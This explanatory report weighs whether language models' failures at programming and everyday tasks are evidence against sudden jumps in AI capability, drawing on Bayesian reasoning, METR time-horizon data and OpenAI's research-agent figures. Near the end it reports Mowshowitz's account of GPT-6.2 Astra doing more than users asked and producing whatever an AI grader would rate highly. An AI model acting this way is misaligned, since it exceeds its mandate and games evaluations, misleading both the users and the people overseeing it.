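# Are language models' failures at programming and basic tasks evidence against sudden jumps in AI capability?

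## What does the argument say, and what is a sudden jump?

Language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, reason and act. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. The models' abilities are uneven, a pattern researchers call jagged. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes leading systems that reach gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. These tasks include counting objects and reasoning about physical space, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of the review.

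Many observers infer from language models' failures at programming and basic tasks that no sudden jump in AI capability is near, and some infer that none is possible. Others reply that larger models, better training and better tools have removed such failures before. Whether the inference works depends on what exactly has failed when a model fails and what would count as a sudden jump, and people often leave both vague.

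### How developers build and use a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a language model, developers break a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the network takes the preceding tokens as input and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If it assigns probability p to the actual next token, the loss at that position is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is small. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns whatever helps it predict the next token, without anyone writing in the rules of grammar or of the programming language Python. Developers find out what it can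 do by testing it afterwards.

At this stage the network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training makes it usable. Developers train it on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose success a computer can test quickly. For programming, the model writes many attempts at a problem, the computer runs each attempt against a set of tests, and the training raises the probability of the steps that led to a pass. Models trained this way often write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and spending more computing time on that reasoning tends to improve the answer. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from post-training techniques. A model can therefore get much better at a task without getting bigger.

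A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. When the model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a test, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. Web search and long-term memory work the same way. A model working in such a loop towards a goal is called an agent.

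When someone reports that "AI cannot do this", the system that failed was one network with one course of post-training, one harness and one prompt. Any of these may have caused the failure. A developer can rewrite a prompt in minutes and a harness in days, while a new network takes months.

### The argument in premises

People seldom write the argument out in full. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

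1. Language models fail at some programming work and at some tasks that people find easy.
2. These failures show that the models lack abilities which general intelligence needs.
3. AI gains missing abilities slowly.
4. A sudden jump would need AI that can program its own successor, and AI that programs badly cannot do so.

Therefore no sudden jump is near.

Yarrow Bouchard sets out the first three steps fairly fully in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), a post presented as a rough draft. Bouchard sees "essentially no chance" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within seven years, where AGI means a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do, is at least as reliable, original and able to cope with new situations, and needs no more examples to learn from. Bouchard argues that a genuinely intelligent system would not keep failing where language models do. One example is the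 Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A group at Apple found that a model did no better at it after they gave it the solving procedure. To Bouchard, this looks like memorising on a vast scale, with a little interpolation between the memorised cases.

Bouchard did not expect agents to improve quickly, because there was too little data to train them on. Developers can use millions of books and much of the internet to train a model to write, but no record of similar size exists of people operating computers step by step towards a goal. Reinforcement learning from scratch could in principle make up for the missing data, but Bouchard says that it worked for the board game Go and failed for the video game StarCraft, where a player has far more possible actions at each moment.

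That expectation looked doubtful within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. But programming is the easiest field to check automatically, so the gain is weaker evidence about work that computers can't check.

People usually make the claim about AI programming its successor in reply to others who expect AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate. They reason that a system that cannot finish an ordinary software project is unlikely to design a better system. Bouchard does not rely on this claim.

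Hardly anyone disputes that models fail at some tasks, but the argument's other three steps are disputed, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others hold. A model might have an ability that a bad prompt fails to bring out. It might lack the ability and then gain it in one training run. Or human researchers might produce the jump with little help from AI. Someone who is 80% sure of each disputed step, and thinks the steps are independent, should be only 51% sure that all three hold (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

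### Four kinds of jump

In this report, a capability jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicted over the same period. Its size can be measured in years of ordinary progress. For example, if a hypothetical index of AI ability has been rising by 10 points a year, the trend predicts a gain of 2.5 points in three months. If a new model arrives after three months and adds 30 points, it exceeds the trend by 27.5 points, or two and three-quarter years of ordinary progress.

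People in this debate have at least four different events in mind, and they slide between them.

The smallest kind of sudden jump is in the score on one task. One generation of models fails nearly every item on a test, and the next passes most of them. This can happen because developers trained the models for that task, and it need not mean that the models have become much better at anything else.

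A larger claim is that the general level of the best models jumps, meaning that their scores rise well above trend on many unrelated tests at once. This might happen if somebody found a much better training method. One surprising result on one test is poor evidence for such a jump.

In the third case, progress speeds up because AI has begun to do AI research. Better AI then speeds up the making of still better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The curve of ability need not have a break. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fixed amount of progress takes 12 months, the same amount again takes 6, then 3, then 1.5. The four steps take 22.5 months instead of the 48 they would have taken at the original speed, and an observer would have noticed nothing unusual for the first year. Writers on the subject use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human research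 ability to far beyond it.

Finally, a sudden jump could come from a new kind of AI, built on a method other than today's language models. The trend for language models could continue unchanged until the new AI overtakes them.

How much a failure counts as evidence depends on which of these jumps is in question. If agents botch long programming jobs, that is some evidence about how soon AI will take over AI research, but close to no evidence about a method that nobody has published yet. Only a speed-up driven by AI doing AI research requires AI that can program its successor. Human programmers could bring about the other kinds of jump without AI's help. Refuting the case for such a speed-up therefore does not rule out the other three kinds, and a leap on one test does not show that the general level of capability is about to leap.

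### Impossible, unlikely and not soon

The argument's conclusion can also be stronger or weaker. In the full title of his sceptical essay *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, deBoer writes that we have no reason to believe this event "Will or Can Actually Happen". The claim that a jump will not happen needs different support from the claim that it cannot. Showing that it cannot happen would require a principle that rules it out, such as a proven limit on what a type of network can compute. A list of failed tests, however long, does not establish such a principle, because each entry describes one system at one date.

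Calling a jump "unlikely" means little without specifying a period. Suppose the chance of a jump is 5% in every year (an invented figure). The chance is then just under 10% within two years and 64% within twenty. One person could call a jump unlikely and another call it likely, even though they agree on every number, because they have different periods in mind. "Not soon" is clearer because it at least refers to a period.

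Bouchard carefully limits the claim to a seven-year window and allows that some later kind of Ai may succeed. Bouchard puts the chance at well under 0.1%, less than the chance of the Green politician Jill Stein winning the US presidency in 2028, and is more than 95% confident in that figure. But a probability this small is only reliable if the reasoning behind it is almost certain to be sound. If Bouchard is wrong in the other 5% of cases and the true chance there is 10%, averaging over both possibilities gives about 0.6%, roughly six times the stated ceiling.

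### When a failure is evidence

Whether an observation supports a hypothesis depends on a comparison. One asks how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true, and how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and in the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) the rule for changing one's mind is a single multiplication:

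new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the hypothesis is that a jump, of any given kind, comes within two years, and the observation is that today's best models fail at some task. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that failure if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of a jump unchanged, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the failure counts against a jump. So the fact that models fail at a task is never enough by itself, because one also has to judge whether models shortly before a jump would have failed at it too.

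Two worked examples, using only invented numbers, show how much depends on that. Both start from a 10% chance of a jump within two years, or odds of 1 to 9 (0.111).

In one case, the failure is a mistake that even clever systems make, such as miscounting the objects in a picture. Suppose the models would make it with probability 0.90 if a jump were coming and 0.98 if none were. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.98, or 0.918, which makes the new odds of a jump 0.102. Although anyone can reproduce the failure, it lowers the chance of a jump only from 10% to about 9.3%.

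In the other case, the failure is more closely related to whatever would drive the jump. For example, agents might be unable to carry a machine learning research project from start to finish. If the probability of this failure is 0.30 when a jump is coming and 0.90 when it is not, the ratio is one third, the new odds are 0.037, and the chance of a jump falls to about 3.6%. That is a substantial change, and someone who accepted those inputs would be right to feel reassured.

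The arithmetic is not in dispute, so the disagreement is about the inputs, specifically whether the ability in question must be present well before a jump or could arrive with it. A failure on a task that people find easy can be embarrassing but provide almost no evidence, because the ratio doesn't depend on how easy the task is for people.

Anyone who counts a failure as evidence against a sudden jump must also count a success as evidence for one. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, explains that the average of the estimates one might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the estimate one held before. In the research-project case, the models succeed with probability 0.70 if a jump is coming and 0.10 if not, so a success would raise the chance of a jump from 10% to about 44%. A sceptic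 who treats the failure as strong evidence but would dismiss a success is being inconsistent. In the miscounting example, a model that stopped making the slip would raise the chance to about 36%, but on the assumptions of that example such a success has a probability of less than 3%.

Adding more failures strengthens the argument less than it seems to. Ten independent failures, each with a ratio of 0.918, would bring the 10% down to about 4.5%. But language models' failures are rarely independent. If a model fails ten puzzles because it perceives images badly, those failures are closer to one observation than to ten, and an eleventh would add almost no evidence.

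What a test result shows about the hypothesis also depends on other assumptions, which philosophers of science call auxiliary hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a planet's measured position, which tests a theory of gravity only if the instruments work. Tests of language models assume that the prompt was clear, that the harness offered the right tools, and that the task had a correct answer. If one of these assumptions is doubtful, the two probabilities in the ratio move closer together and the failure becomes weaker evidence.

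### The case that failures look the same until late

Yudkowsky also made the best-known argument that these ratios are near 1 for the question of timing, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay first appeared that October, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which he is associated, announced it in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

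The title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, while a student sitting with two actors who feigned calm reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone know that everyone else knows about the fire, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm and that every sign of it will remain open to dispute until it arrives.

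Yudkowsky's historical cases concern people who were about to succeed. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky says, though he has not kept the citation, that between those two events Fermi also put net power from fission fifty years off, if it was possible at all. In 1933, when splitting atoms was laborious work done by hand, Ernest Rutherford called energy from the atom "moonshine".

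Yudkowsky argues that people usually say "fifty years" when they don't see how to do something, and that this feels the same whether the solution is fifty years off or two. Outsiders are even less able to judge, because the date depends on what the best-informed people in the world know, and most experts are not among them. Researchers who judge the distance by how hard the work feels today also fail to account for better tools. Yudkowsky guesses, partly from answers he got on Twitter, that one computer science graduate can do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

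Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel on which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, the panellists gave two answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs scored 50 to 60%, and the panellist who gave this answer felt sure they would not reach 80 to 90%. Within months, a paper reported up to 70%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the forecast still stood when he wrote, but he was struck by how tentative the experts became once they had to name something definite.

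Yudkowsky lists three reasons that researchers give for thinking AGI is distant: they do not know how to build it, their work is very hard, and they see every day how stupid their systems still are. The historical cases, in which Wright and Fermi misjudged how far off a technology was, bear on the first two reasons. Neither case is about a machine that kept failing a standard test until just before it worked. The third reason is the argument from failures, which Yudkowsky answers only briefly, saying that people who wait to be impressed by a machine's general intelligence will be waiting for AGI itself.

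The ratio also depends on how often experts say "far off" when the event is near, and the cases show only that they sometimes do. Experts presumably say it nearly always when the event really is far off, and Yudkowsky grants that people were calling flight decades away when it was decades away. But a few famous cases, remembered because they were surprises, can't establish whether the frequency for near events is 0.9 or 0.3, the values that separated a trivial update from a large one in the worked examples. So the essay is good evidence that a confident "not for decades" deserves little weight, and weaker evidence that no failure deserves any.

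Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, disputed the idea that the world is stuck in one state of uncertainty. She pointed out that even real fire alarms don't always make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people seated among actors stay put while an alarm rings. She thinks societies usually respond to danger because evidence accumulates and some individuals risk embarrassment early, and she expects both the evidence and the discussion to keep changing until AGI. If she is right, the record of failures a year before a jump should look different from the record ten years before.

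The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made the more definite claim that certain "canaries" would collapse well before AGI, like the birds that once warned miners of gas. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, raises the objection that there may not be much time between the collapse and AGI. This matters because a current failure is stronger evidence against a jump if it would have to disappear long before one. Suppose again a 10% chance of a jump within two years, equally likely at any time in that period, and a canary that would certainly still be alive today if no jump were coming. If the canary dies 18 months before the jump, finding it alive now cuts the chance to 2.7%. If it dies six months before, finding it alive cuts the chance only to 7.7%.

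### Could any failure count?

Someone might go further than Yudkowsky and hold that a jump may be close no matter what the models fail at, now or later. The usual reply is that this view cannot be tested. As the *Inductive Logic* entry states more formally, a claim about how the world happens to be must allow for some possible evidence against it. Yudkowsky's essay on expected evidence opens with a similar warning from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. In those trials, a bad life counted as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous.

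In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge against Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, calling their theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence. The three writers run an AI company and say at the outset that they are answering critics of their work. They are disputing the claim that advanced AI trained by present methods would have alien goals and kill everyone, so their charge does not automatically apply to a claim about timing.

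This objection would only partly succeed against the fire-alarm essay. Yudkowsky says that failures tell us little either way, and it is coherent to assign evidence a likelihood ratio of 1. He would be repeating the error of Spee's trial if he counted failures as signs that AGI is near, but he does not. He also predicts that no sign everybody accepts will appear before AGI arrives, which events could refute.

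The essay gives no reason for any particular starting estimate. If failures cannot change the 10%, it must be based on something else, and something else must be able to lower it. Years without a jump can eventually do so. Someone who gave a jump an even chance in every two-year period would have had only a 3% chance of seeing ten years go by without one. A quicker check is to ask those who expect a jump what is the least impressive thing that AI must be able to do by the end of next year if they are right. This reverses the question Yudkowsky put to the panel.

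## What do language models still fail at?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, estimates that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures are a good test of whether language models still fail at some programming work, because the tasks came from people's jobs and the agents were among the strongest anywhere. The agents still failed at almost two in three of the longer tasks in October, but an accurate description of their abilities from March would have been badly out of date by then.

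Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, which means checking whether a model in training is still improving and whether anything has broken. They succeeded 35% of the time when launching a run, and only 25% when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, also lists OpenAI's success rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

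The agents did best at watching and reporting, and worst at a demanding kind of programming, even though programming is the field where developers can most easily train models against automatic tests. Code can pass its tests and still be slow, hard to maintain or wrong for the system around it. TechRadar notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

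Some of the improvement since March may have come from a change in which tasks researchers give to agents, a possibility OpenAI warned about, as the news site Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of awkward ones in both March and October. If routine tasks rise from 8% to 65% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% although the agents have not changed. A shift that large in seven months is hard to believe, but a smaller one could explain some of the rise. Researchers may instead give agents harder work as they come to trust them, in which case the published rates would understate the improvement.

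OpenAI researchers value these agents despite the failures. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. Some also complained that the agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close review.

OpenAI's previous report, from September, is not directly comparable because it counted tasks completed with human help as successes, which raises the success rate. More than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

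### How METR measures a time horizon

OpenAI's figures describe one company, and outsiders cannot inspect the tasks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, compares models from many developers on the same tasks. It reports each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR collects tasks of very different lengths. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as a question about a programming language's syntax. The longest take many hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) describes one that takes about eight hours, in which the programmer must speed up a tool for testing trading strategies without breaking any of its functions. METR hires programmers to do the tasks, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent on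 the same tasks, and a computer scores the attempts.

For each agent, METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time the task takes people. The group's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* specifies a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones. When the curve uses the logarithm of task length, one can write it like this:

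success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the time horizon (the task length at which the success rate is 50%), and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 4 hours and k equal to 1 should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. An agent may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or fail at it after a whole night. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose to measure length because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. The time human experts needed also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

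The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. Lee gives the values up to Claude Opus 4.6. The value for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is the one the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discusses in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026). The last value is less certain because Hamza Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays it from a report by The Information.

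| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one working week |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, which works out at one doubling every 4.7 months.

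The recent values are much less precise than they look. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, but the hardest tasks in the set took people only about 30 hours. Most of the tasks that determined the original result took 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, there is very little data to fix the upper end of the curve. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

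Longer tasks would solve this problem, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Without longer tasks, a new model can appear to improve suddenly because the test has no hard tasks left. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may have been real or a statistical artefact.

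### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), having added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal, horizons now double about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), was 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Horizons grow tenfold in a year at the newer pace, compared with a little under fourfold at the older one.

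Models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

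A result of zero is striking, but its significance depends on how strict the standard was. METR's staff design evaluations professionally, and they might also reject most proposals from capable people who had never worked there. The test involving philosophical arguments is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison.

Newsroom America gives a likely reason for the pattern. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. This training is harder to apply when success is hard to define precisely or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the open-ended tests and said the models' poor results did not surprise him.

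Automatic checking does not guarantee success either. METR also had AI models enter the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Only training time counts, and human contestants had cut it from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 recorded improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models started from one of the late records and could each spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no real gain. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 cut it by about 1.5%. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1%.

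The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. The agents had an unusually hard starting point because people had already found the easy improvements. Human contestants also spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Still, the task has a clear score, so vague instructions cannot explain the models' weakness here. The models in the trial were all older than GPT-6 Astra.

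### Nine minutes or a working week

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) that people who read that an AI can do a week's work overestimate it by a very large factor if they expect it to do a week of their own work. Using OpenAI's two reports and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its model Gemini Argon, he estimates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards from the company's data because some failures come from ambiguous or unsolvable requests and from faults in the tools that the agents use.

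Naam compares these figures with estimates from benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a general score for AI ability, and among the models METR has tested, a five-point increase corresponds to roughly a doubling of the 80% horizon. Applying that rule to newer models gives a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the figure above, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

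OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. In October, the odds of success were 0.85 on two-to-four-hour tasks (46% success against 54% failure) and 0.54 on four-to-eight-hour tasks, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by about 0.63. An 80% success rate means odds of 4. If a typical task in the shorter group takes 2.8 hours and the same multiplier holds for shorter tasks, reaching those odds requires halving the length about 3.4 times, to 16 minutes.

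This matches Naam's figure, though partly by luck, since his includes an adjustment that this calculation lacks. Two data points are also a weak basis for such a long extrapolation. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the answer would have been 36 minutes, and at 40% it would have been 2 minutes. Naam's estimate has a better basis because OpenAI published rates for several task lengths. Still, the calculation shows that his figure is of a plausible size and that small errors in the data could change it greatly.

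Applying the same method to the March figures gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes, so it barely changed in seven months. But the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling about every five months. If these rough numbers are right, agents at OpenAI quickly became able to do longer tasks some of the time but hardly improved at doing them reliably. Naam's claim that real-world progress is slow would then be true of reliable performance, but much less true of performance at a 50% success rate. OpenAI also updated its methods between the September and November reports, which is another reason to be cautious about any trend over four months.

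One reply to Naam is that METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the task, while companies' internal estimates are for specialists who already know the code. Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish as much as ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps of 33 and 41 would shrink to about 3 and 4. He thinks this difference in expertise explains some of the gap, but not nearly all of it.

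Another reply is that agents sometimes do far better than their measured horizon suggests. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which turns code written in the C language into machine instructions. Such projects would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people expected. However, these projects have unusually exact specifications, unlike most requests from a colleague at OpenAI, and a compiler's author can test it against thousands of existing programs.

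Both sets of numbers can therefore be right about different kinds of work. An agent may finish a week-long job if somebody has written down exactly what counts as success, yet fail at a half-hour job that depends on knowing what the team tried last month. Naam's minutes are the better guide for an employer deciding what to delegate without supervision, but they come from only two companies. Google has published figures for just one period, which is too little to show its rate of progress. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which he criticises for making METR black out the most compelling evidence in a study of the company.

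### Criticisms of the METR graph

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's measurements provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He first criticizes the tasks. METR acknowledged in its original paper that a computer had to be able to score every task, that none involved working with other agents, and that few penalized a single mistake. It also rated the tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test. On the messier half, none of the models in that paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

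Some of the tasks may also have been in the models' training data. Most of METR's data came from a collection of software tasks called HCAST, and about a third of those tasks have public solutions. A model that has memorised a solution will appear more capable than it is. Witkin points out that this inflates success on only some tasks, which makes the fitted curve harder to interpret.

His most serious complaint is about METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR based them on 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, and recruited the programmers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more, though it also offered bonuses for finishing quickly. If the programmers worked more slowly than they could have, METR overestimated the length of its tasks and therefore the models' horizons.

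Errors in the human times affect individual horizons more than the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested the effect of such errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the typical difference between one programmer and another could raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, made the horizons 28 to 47% longer.

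An error by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. So Witkin's complaint about the human times is a good reason to distrust a claim such as "this model can do twelve-hour tasks", but a weak reason to doubt that horizons have been growing fast. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error that could change the trend itself. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better programmers, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others. METR has not released the data needed to check this. Philip Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that a co-author of METR's original paper has explained why he thinks its central findings withstand the criticism.

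In *The latest AI scaling graph* (Marcus and Davis, 2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but raise a more basic objection, that the vertical axis makes little sense. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length. GPT-4 might score 50% on a set of counting and question-answering tasks that takes people 30 seconds on average, and also on a set that takes them 20 minutes. Its four-minute horizon would then reflect METR's choice of tasks as much as the model's ability.

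This is a strong argument against reading the horizon as a general measure of what AI can do, a claim METR did not make in its technical paper. Marcus and Davis mainly blame the group's blog and social media posts, and the people who spread them. The objection is weaker against comparisons between models on the same tasks. If a later model solves tasks that an earlier one failed, it has improved at those tasks, whatever units one uses. Comparisons are less reliable when METR replaces some of the tasks, as it did in January and November 2026. In January, METR combined its new estimates for recent models with its old estimates for early ones and got the same doubling time as before. That is reassuring, although the early models had not been tested on the new tasks.

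In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) extends the objection to every measure of AI progress. A good scale has equal steps, as Celsius does, and he argues that no scale for AI ability has this property. In METR's own series, the rise from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (3 hours to 12) is far larger in hours than all the earlier rises together, but it is two doublings, the same as going from one minute to four. The same scores therefore rise explosively when graphed in hours and form a nearly straight line when graphed in doublings.

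Marcus returned to the graph when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, arguing in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Naam estimates that the same model's horizon at an 80% success rate is only 4 hours. Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from better harnesses and conventional software such as code interpreters, and less from the language models themselves. He may well be right about this, and it matters for predicting whether larger language models will keep improving, but an employer or attacker who uses the whole system gets the same result either way.

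### Everyday tasks and jaggedness

The argument against sudden jumps also relies on failures at tasks that people find easy. These failures persist in the newest models, which still have the mixture of strengths and weaknesses that Bengio and colleagues described. In late November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and a human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In the same issue, he described AI systems as still remarkably bad at writing.

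Mowshowitz found an even plainer contrast in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he says the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He says it tends to do more than it was asked to do, and is good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which is not always what the user meant. He had thought such problems were over. This is one writer's impression, although he says most of the feedback he saw was negative, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with".

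This mix of strengths and failures seems strange because these abilities go together in people. A person who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly count the apples in a photograph and follow a simple request. Language models acquire their abilities differently, and what is easy for them depends on different things.

Language models can fail at simple tasks such as counting letters. In their 2025 article, Marcus and Davis mocked a model's failure to find the letter "r" in "strawberry". Models have this trouble because they don't receive individual letters. They receive numbers that each stand for a whole chunk of text, such as "berry", and can learn how a chunk is spelled only indirectly, from text that spells it out. If a model can run code, it can write a one-line program that counts the letters exactly.

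The order of difficulty of tasks is different for people, language models and ordinary software. People find counting the words in a long passage simple but slow, and language models have trouble with it. Yet, as Marcus and Davis point out, a standard Unix command has done it almost flawlessly for decades.

People find a task easy when evolution or years of daily practice have prepared them for it, as with seeing, moving and guessing what a colleague means. They are barely aware of the skill involved, and little of this practice is recorded as text. A task tends to be easy for a language model when the training data contain many examples of it, a computer could check the answer during training, and the prompt contains everything the model needs. Advanced mathematics often meets all three conditions, although most people find it very hard.

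Understanding a vague request often meets none of these conditions. When a manager asks an assistant to "tidy up the Friday report", the assistant knows who will read it, what annoyed the manager last time and which figures must not change. A model that has only the request and the file has to guess. In March 2025, METR wrote that models could not reliably handle even low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. That judgment was about much weaker systems than today's, but it shows why a job made up of short, easy actions can still be hard. To decide which of forty emails can wait, for example, an assistant has to understand the person who received them, even if each email takes only a minute to answer.

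METR's graph doesn't measure some everyday abilities. Marcus gives the example of watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and then discussing the main plot turns. Many people could do this easily. A longer time horizon on software tasks is hardly any evidence about whether a model could do it too.

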